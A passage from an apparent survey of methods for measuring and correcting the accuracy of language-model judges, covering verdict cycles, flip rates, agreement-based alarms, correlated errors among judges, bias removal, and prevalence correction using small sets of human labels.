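Averaging over questions removed most cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 chatbots, the average win rates contained none. But AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with a single baseline, and the rankings changed with the choice of baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

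Gupta and Kumar looked for cycles in individual documents by having four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. The table shows their results for coherence. The last column is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of summarization systems that the judge and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Articles with at least one cycle | Agreement with the human ranking |
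|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 0.071 |

Mistral, the judge with the most cycles, agreed least with people, as SAGE would predict. But the judge with the fewest cycles came third, and the differences in cycle rates did not indicate how far behind Mistral would be. Mistral's cycle rate was only 4.1%, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses, yet its ranking of the eight systems matched people's barely better than chance. Its tau of 0.071 means that it ranked 15 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people and 13 in the opposite order, although a ranking of only eight systems is a small test.

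Gupta and Kumar stress that low overall cycle rates hide problems in particular articles. Across all four criteria, between a third and two-thirds of articles had at least one cycle. This is partly because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% produces almost one cycle for every two articles. In the worst case, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples for one article formed cycles, more than the 14 expected from coin tosses. That article accounted for about a quarter of Mistral's cycles for coherence. A tester could find such an article without labels and send it to a person.

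Removing the cycles didn't make the rankings more accurate. Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest set of verdicts that would eliminate every cycle, which is close to what SAGE's global score counts. Compared with a simple ranking by wins, agreement with people rose from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, fell from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini and stayed the same for the other two models. A cycle shows that one of its verdicts is wrong but not which one, so the repair may reverse a verdict that was right.

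### Ranking judges and measuring one judge

The formula for order swaps helps to reconcile these results. A judge's error rate is e = f/2 + w, where f is the flip rate and w is the share of pairs on which the judge is wrong in both orders. Consistency checks measure f and miss w. Here are four imaginary judges:

| Judge | Flip rate (f) | Wrong in both orders (w) | Error rate (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
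| P | 60% | 12% | 42% |
| Q | 30% | 8% | 23% |
| R | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| S | 8% | 10% | 14% |

The rank correlation between flip rate and error rate is 0.8, about the same as SAGE's on LLMBar. Flip rates are useful for avoiding P and Q, but someone using them to pick the best judge would choose S, which makes nearly twice as many errors as R.

Flip rates differ widely when judges range widely in ability. Weak models often can't tell which answer is better and choose by position or at random, which makes them both inconsistent and inaccurate. SAGE's 13 models span such a range, and so did the judges in the earlier studies that found strong correlations between flip rate and accuracy. Among good judges, flip rates are low, and most of the remaining errors may be consistent ones, caused for example by a shared preference for confident prose or a gap in knowledge. The flip rate is then a poor guide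 to which judge is better.

Even a perfect correlation between flip rates and error rates wouldn't give any judge's error rate. If all four judges got another 10% of pairs wrong in both orders, instead of right in both, every error rate would rise by 10 points, but the flip rates and the correlation would stay the same. A tester could use labeled items to fit a line that converts flip rates into error rates, but the line would apply only to similar judges and items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate, for example, more than tripled between SAGE's easy and hard sets.

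Comparisons between judges should therefore use the same items, which removes the test-set effect that Zhu demonstrated. They also work best when nobody has tuned the judges for consistency, because a developer can reduce a judge's flip rate to zero without making it more accurate.

Inconsistency can also help rank a single panel's verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. Ba and colleagues' risk score, which is partly based on inconsistency, had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.79 (0.5 is chance) for finding a panel's wrong verdicts on five benchmarks. That is good enough to help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check first, but not to estimate how many are wrong.

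## Agreement between judges as a substitute for labels

Rerunning a judge can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A second judge may not make the same mistake, so comparing their verdicts can expose it.

Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers pass or fail, each answer has one right verdict, and the judges differ on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one judge is wrong. They have therefore made at least 30 errors between them, and at least one judge has made 15 or more. In general, if d is the share of answers on which they differ and b is the share on which both are wrong, their error rates add up to

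e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

so the higher of the two is at least d/2. The verdicts give d but not b. If the judges agree on all 100 answers, d is 0, and they could both be right every time or wrong every time. A disagreement also doesn't show who is at fault, since one judge could be perfect and the other wrong on all 30.

### No-knowledge alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this reasoning to a standard that the tester chooses, such as being right on more than half of the answers that deserve each verdict. The alarm sounds if no possible answer key would let every judge meet the standard. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, give a procedure that needs only each judge's totals:

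1. Count how many answers each judge passed.
2. Assume some number of answers that really deserve a pass.
3. Work out how many right verdicts of each kind each judge could have given.
4. Check whether every judge could meet the standard.
5. Repeat for every possible number of deserved passes. If at least one judge falls short each time, sound the alarm.

The third step rests on a simple constraint. Suppose that Q_p of the Q answers deserve a pass, and that a judge passes R answers, C_p of them rightly. Its other R − C_p passes went to answers that deserve a fail, so the number of fails it got right is

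C_f = (Q − Q_p) − (R − C_p)

C_p can't exceed R or Q_p, and C_f must lie between 0 and Q − Q_p.

If judge X passes two of ten answers and judge Y passes eight of the same ten, X can be right about at most two of the answers that deserve to pass, and Y about at most two of those that deserve to fail.

| Answers that deserve a pass | X's best accuracy on deserved passes | Y's best accuracy on deserved fails |
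|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 100% |

In every row, shown or omitted, at least one judge is at or below 40%. The alarm therefore goes off for any standard above 40%, but it can't identify the faulty judge.

With three possible verdicts, each judge has nine unknown counts, one for each combination of the judge's verdict and the correct verdict. These must be whole numbers that add up to the judge's total for each verdict and to the totals in the assumed answer key. A linear programme, a common method for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities, can check whether any such counts meet the standard.

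A correctly calculated alarm is never false, because the tester has tried every possible set of totals for the answer key, including the true one. If the alarm doesn't go off, some answer key would let all the judges meet the standard, but that key may not be the true one. Two judges that pass the same eight answers will never set off the alarm, even if all eight should fail. An alarm based on totals can also miss disagreements between judges. If two judges each pass a different half of the answers, their totals match even though they disagree on every answer. Comparing their verdicts answer by answer would catch this.

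Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) demonstrates the alarm on 25 MT-Bench comparisons, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors. GPT-4 chose the first model 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times, while the benchmark's authors did so 5, 10 and 10 times. The paper reports that the alarm sounds for any standard above 46%.

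The published counts don't support that figure. If the right verdicts were 6 for the first model, 15 for the second and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of verdict, even when their verdicts are compared item by item. The alarm should therefore sound only if the required accuracy is above two-thirds. Judged against human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right on only one of seven ties, so an alarm set at 50% would have missed a serious failure.

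### Estimating error rates from agreement

An alarm only gives an upper limit on how well the judges could have done. A method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, for doctors who assessed the same patients, estimates each judge's error rates, but it assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Among answers that deserve a pass, for example, a judge must be no more or less likely to get an answer wrong when another judge does.

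A simplified version shows how agreement can then reveal accuracy. Let pᵢ be the probability that judge i is right, whichever verdict an answer deserves. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, and combining them gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

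If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement. The tester therefore has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance. Ba and colleagues, who use the method as a baseline, use the majority vote to choose between the two solutions.

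The full method allows different error rates for answers that deserve a pass and answers that deserve a fail. If π is the share that deserve a pass, the probability of a set of votes is

P(v₁, …, v_K) = π ∏ⱼ P(vⱼ | pass) + (1 − π) ∏ⱼ P(vⱼ | fail)

Multiplying the judges' separate probabilities relies on the independence assumption. A computer starts with guesses of the error rates, uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to deserve a pass, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

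A shared bias can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose that on 20% of answers, some misleading feature, such as confident prose, leads all three judges to the wrong verdict. On the rest, each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Any two judges agree on all of the misleading answers and on 82% of the others, so they agree on 85.6% overall. The formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.712, or an estimated accuracy of 92%.

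More data may not expose the mistake. If passes and fails are equally common and the feature misleads the judges equally on both, these three judges produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as three independent judges with 92% accuracy would.

Medical researchers use the same model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 data sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to detect or miss the disease together. The independence model typically overestimated how often those two tests detected the disease, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points. The usual checks for dependence identified the correct pair in only 10% to 12% of the data sets and wrongly identified the other two tests in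 50% to 65%.

### How often judges share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges depart from independence. Nine models from seven developers each answered 1,000 items from four datasets. In three of the datasets, the models decided how two sentences relate or which explanation is more plausible, and the reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they compared pairs of answers.

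Kohli calculated the correlation between each two judges' errors, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the MNLI items, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

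| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy predicted for independent judges | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene estimation improved on a simple majority vote only on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

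Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. If the human majority is wrong about an item, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for models from the same developer, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeated votes from one judge help even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the error correlation between repeated votes on LLMBar was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest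 Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

When every judge is wrong, choosing among their verdicts can't help. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in all but one of the sets scored on an ordered scale, their four judges all missed the same 17.2% to 31.5% of human scores. In the remaining set, ELLIPSE, all four missed 64.0%. Agreement among human raters was only 51.4% there, so some of the misses may reflect disputed scores.

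Shared errors can also distort comparisons between the models under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Some judges markedly overestimated the accuracy of models from their own developer.

Contreras found that judges' verbosity ratings tracked word count more closely than people's ratings did (0.87 against 0.44). This is weaker evidence of a shared bias, because noise in the human ratings may explain much of the gap. If the three judges, which came from different developers, do share a bias toward counting words, it will remain after their ratings are averaged, and checking whether they agree won't detect it.

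Agreement is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. Two judges that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but two models that make unrelated mistakes in a calculation will rarely reach the same number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems. The same models agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and four of those six were genuine errors that came from a shared convention or rule of thumb.

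Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) instead uses the correlation between votes, which needs no labels. It estimates that 16 votes on the outcome of an A/B test (a trial of two versions of a product) carry as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. But 16 votes that were always correct would also be perfectly correlated, and this measure would count them as one. A high correlation between votes can therefore mean that judges share errors or that they are all right. The paper also recommends checking whether judges agree with each other much more than with the truth, which requires labels.

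### Modeling what judges share

Several recent methods try to separate quality from whatever else makes judges agree. Each replaces independence with a different assumption.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models judges' votes with a term for each pair of judges, which makes the two more or less likely to agree than if their votes depended only on the true label. In the most flexible version, these terms can depend on which of the two labels is true. With six judges, this raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries, compared with a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent.

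The extra flexibility requires more judges. With three judges, the flexible version has 13 unknowns, but three yes-or-no votes form only eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies. With six judges, there are 43 unknowns and 63 independent frequencies. Even then, the method assumes that pairwise terms capture all the dependence between judges, and that the two groups it finds in the votes are right and wrong answers rather than, say, long and short ones.

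*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of quality and shared confounders, which are other influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. It assumes that few judges are linked in other ways. The version for numerical scores also assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence, so if length were stronger, this version would report length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard when that assumption is in doubt.

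CARE had a lower average error than majority voting and simple averaging on all six scoring datasets. Its results on preference datasets were less consistent. On SHP, its two versions scored 54.3% and 69.5%, while majority voting scored 62.6%. A developer without labels couldn't have known which version to use.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that judges' scores alone can't always settle which influence is quality. In a simple case, the scores x from a panel are

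x = uq + vc

where q is quality, c is a confounder, and u and v record how strongly each judge responds to them. If q and c vary independently and by the same amount, and the judges respond to them in equally strong but unrelated ways, exchanging the two leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The scores fit "these judges mostly reward quality" exactly as well as "these judges mostly reward length", however many answers the judges score.

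VoirDire therefore changes the answers, much as Xu and colleagues did when they showed judges the same content at two lengths. A program or language model rewrites an answer to alter its formatting or wordiness without changing its quality. If the rewrite changes the confounder by δ, the scores change by

x′ − x = vδ + noise

and quality cancels. The method then reduces the influence of whatever moved the scores and gives less weight to judges that reacted strongly.

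VoirDire had a lower average error than the best existing method on Yelp reviews (0.508 against 0.694) and higher accuracy than the best existing method on RewardBench 2 (65.8% against 60.5%). On CivilComments, a set of online comments, it did slightly worse than CARE (73.9% against 74.7%).

These gains depend on rewrites that preserve quality and cover the biases that matter. If a rewrite made an answer clearer, the method would learn to ignore clarity, and a bias that no rewrite covers may remain. Creating the rewrites requires no labels, but Shin and Sala used a labeled validation set to choose the kinds of rewrite and the strength of the correction.

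## What a small set of human labels adds

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers pass or fail and passes 700 of them. Its verdicts stay the same when the tester reruns it, rewords the prompt or pads the answers. It doesn't favor its own answers, and other judges agree with its verdicts. These results don't show how many of the 700 answers are good.

A tester can have people mark a sample of the answers as good or bad to estimate two rates that probes without human labels don't measure. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.

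### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good answers, p the judge's pass rate, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Medical researchers have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. If the judge above has a sensitivity of 0.9, the true share of good answers depends heavily on its specificity:

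| Specificity | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 714 | 643 | 57 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 540 | 160 | 0.60 |

The judge passes 700 answers in both cases, but nearly three times as many bad ones get through in the second.

The raw pass rate can be wrong in either direction. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, it is too high when fewer than 80% of the answers are good and too low when more than 80% are.

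The correction makes the overall rate more accurate but doesn't fix individual verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points even though 24 verdicts were wrong. Correcting that rate doesn't help someone who uses individual verdicts to filter training data.

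The denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the judge's pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0, which makes the formula undefined. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that overall accuracy can hide this weakness when most answers are good.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same reasoning to adjust a safety limit. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails on at most 5% of requests, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 10% of good answers. The judge would flag 13.5% of answers from a model exactly at the limit (0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.135), so the developer should compare the judge's flag rate with 13.5% instead of 5%.

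### Uncertainty from the labeled set

The tester knows q₀ and q₁ only from a sample, and errors in them carry over into θ. Lee and colleagues therefore include three sources of uncertainty in the variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the labeled set. Judge verdicts are inexpensive, so a tester can make the first term as small as desired by having the judge mark more answers, but only more human labels reduce the other two terms.

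For the judge with a specificity of 0.8, labels for 100 good and 100 bad answers give a 95% interval for θ of 0.71 ± 0.08. Treating the two rates as exact would give ± 0.04, which is too narrow. With a specificity of 0.6, J falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the interval widens to 0.60 ± 0.12.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 labels, intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

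They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1. The example assumes a pass rate of 0.3, a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, which makes θ 0. A share can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. A tester whose model gets a middling share of answers right will probably need more labels for an interval that short.

With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible values. In the study of recommenders, the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a difference between two experimental conditions, which shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. Because each condition had only 48 labeled items, both the corrected difference and the size of the drop are imprecise.

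### Using the labels without the judge

The tester could also have people mark 200 randomly chosen answers and report the share they passed. In the example with θ at 0.71, this gives an interval of ± 0.06, narrower than the ± 0.08 from combining 200 labels with 1,000 judge verdicts. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected interval would still be about ± 0.07.

The judge has to be quite accurate before the correction beats using the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to be above about 85%, and higher still when θ is far from one half. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate for all seven. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

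Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

θ = (share that people passed) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labeled answers)

Suppose people pass 68% of a labeled sample, while the judge passes 66% of that sample and 70% of the full set. The judge's two rates suggest that the sample was slightly harder than average. With λ = 0.5, half of the judge's 4-point gap is added to the human figure, which raises the estimate from 68% to 70%. The tester chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. A useless judge gets a λ near 0, which leaves the human figure almost unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this approach more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity formula in simulations with about 20 to 200 human labels for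 2,000 answers.

### Reusing labels for another model

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tester can reuse them in the formula for a new set of answers, even if the share of good answers has changed. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs labels from the same mix of answers.

That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose 70% of model A's answers are good and 65% of model B's are. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. It will pass 69% of A's answers and 72.5% of B's. If the tester applies A's rates to both models, the corrected figures are 70% for A and 75% for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 3.5 points to 5 because it divides the gap by J, which is 0.7 at A's rates.

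In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such mismatches in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
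| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Favoritism within the Gemma family can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large showed nearly the same gap. When Fiedler reused one set of rates for both models, a comparison ranked the better model below the worse one, and the interval excluded the true difference.

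Fiedler recommends checking that J is similar for both models before sharing rates between them. This check needs labels for each model, so sharing rates saves money only on later evaluations of the same models.

Judges' error rates estimated on one set of items can also produce wrong corrections when applied to easier items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* estimated these rates on a full set of items and used them to correct scores that came mostly from easier subsets. The judges made fewer mistakes on the easier items, so the formula overcorrected. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%. In 28 of those, the entire 95% interval was above 100%, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

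### Three ways to use few labels

A labeled set too small to measure a judge's error rates may still be large enough to help decide whether to correct for length. Comparisons alone can't separate a preference for length from real quality, so Xu and colleagues propose using a few trusted labels to make this decision. The tester collects labels for some pairs of answers, ranks the answers with and without the correction, and uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

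They tested this gate on 60 pools of answers and five judges, drawing 100 different sets of labels for each pool. That makes 6,000 decisions for each number of labels.

| Trusted labels | Switched on where the correction helps | Switched on where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | 0 of 6,000 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 of 6,000 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 of 6,000 |

Decisions about the same pool aren't independent, so the 6,000 decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. Xu and colleagues count pools instead, and zero failures in 60 pools gives an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate. The limit should be higher if the 60 include pools where the correction helps, because a harmful switch-on is impossible in those pools.

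The gate is safe mainly because it tends to leave the correction off. With 10 labels, it left the correction off in two-thirds of the pools that needed it. With 40 labels, judges found 76% of the best answers in those pools, compared with about 61% without correction and 85% with the correction always on. The gate used in the experiments was probably also stricter than the stated rule, under which a tie switches the correction on. Ties should be common with five labels, yet the correction almost never came on where it would have done harm.

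A stronger model may supply the trusted labels instead of people, at a cost of about $0.14 for 40 labels. If that model is also biased toward elaboration, its labels will tend to favor the uncorrected ranking, and the gate will stay off when it should be on.

A tester can also choose more carefully which answers people label. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, wanted to estimate the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores:

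1. Have the judge and several other models score every answer.
2. Calculate the average correlation between the judge and the other models on the full set.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that the budget allows.
4. Pick the subset on which that correlation is closest to its value on the full set.
5. Have people score the answers in that subset, and calculate the judge's correlation with them.

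The method assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Across 75 combinations of judge and scoring criterion, it reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and reached the same error with 32.5% fewer labels. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. A developer selects a subset only once, so the method modestly improves their odds of a lower error. The subset is also not a purely random sample, so standard confidence intervals don't strictly apply.

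The third method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), estimates the share of a model's answers that are failures. It uses the labeled set to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the error rates within their ranges. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labeled failures, for example, the 75% range for the share it catches is roughly 0.67 to 0.87.

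In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the ranges cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. Estimating one rate for answers the judge was confident about and another for those it was less confident about cut the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

Wrong bounds on the judge's error rates cause bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for the case where the tester fixes an error rate at the wrong value. When failures are rare, the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags matters most. At a true failure rate of 5%, a small error in the value used for that share biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the value used for the share of failures caught. The labeled set should therefore contain plenty of good answers when failures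 are rare.

### Whether removing a bias makes a judge more accurate

Human labels can also show whether removing a bias found by a probe improved the judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* describes a case where the judge got worse. The bias was a preference for answers that look well sourced. When two answers had the same content but only one had source labels or citation markers, GPT-5.5 chose that one 85.8% of the time. Increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations removed the preference.

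The researchers then tested the same prompts on 100 pairs of answers with a real but moderate difference in quality. In each pair, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting argument. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time, so the bias caused no errors on these pairs. With a prompt that told the judge to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, Claude chose it 11% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. That prompt deliberately pushed judges toward ties as a stress test, so the milder prompt's result is more relevant to ordinary use.

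Some of the judges' ties were justified. On another 100 pairs, where the difference was very slight, both people and judges nearly always called a tie. On the moderate pairs, though, people had tied only 12% of the items that Claude tied under the correctness-first prompt. Choosing items at random would have given about 9%.

Probes without human labels could easily have missed this loss. The judges passed the test on answers with the same content, where a tie is right, and still picked the right answer in at least 93% of the pairs where one conclusion was plainly wrong. The loss appeared only in pairs between those two extremes, where the researchers needed people to confirm that the answers really differed.

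A two-step procedure avoided most of the damage. The first call removed the citations and recorded each answer's content, including any missing support, and the second compared the two records. With this procedure, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single call. The first call does part of the judging by noting missing support, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison alone.

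Other attempts at debiasing have gone better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges criticized their own first verdicts for a named bias and then judged again. This raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a verbosity test from 76.4% to 91.6% and rarely made any judge worse. But the tests were built around each bias and may not include the moderate differences that the citation prompts erased.

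Soumik measured agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a broader test. Judging in both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not improve significantly. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so the prompt did more than remove bias. These gains therefore don't show that a less biased judge is more accurate.

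A few labels can also show whether a preference is a bias. In 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges chose the version with headings and bullet points over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Thirty pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that most of these judges choose formatted answers far more often than readers do.

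### When human panels disagree

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people don't always agree on the labels. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. A developer could report either result as the judge's agreement with humans.

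The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless, since each one's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four. The experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the crowd's, so the judge wasn't unusually bad at predicting the crowd's ratings. Using a model 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowd near zero.

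The two panels seem to have measured different things. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on which news article was being summarized.

Some of the experts' agreement may come from conforming to one another. They rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first scores. A standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan therefore doesn't conclude that either panel is right, or that the difference between them comes from expertise.

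This is a serious objection to treating human labels as a fixed standard, and the inconsistency of the students in the SAGE study supports it. The labels can still be useful, because sensitivity and specificity are always measured against somebody's judgment, and θ is the share of answers that the labelers would pass. Narayanan replies that developers should name the panel whenever they report agreement. If experts and ordinary readers both matter, a developer can estimate θ separately for each.

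Naming the panel doesn't guarantee that its ratings suit the purpose. A company that writes summaries for the general public might prefer the crowd's ratings to the experts', but the crowd's ratings in SummEval barely distinguish one system from another, so the company would have to collect new ones to choose a system. Readers can rarely detect such a problem from published data. Narayanan examined 13 sets of human labels used to check judges, and only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels.
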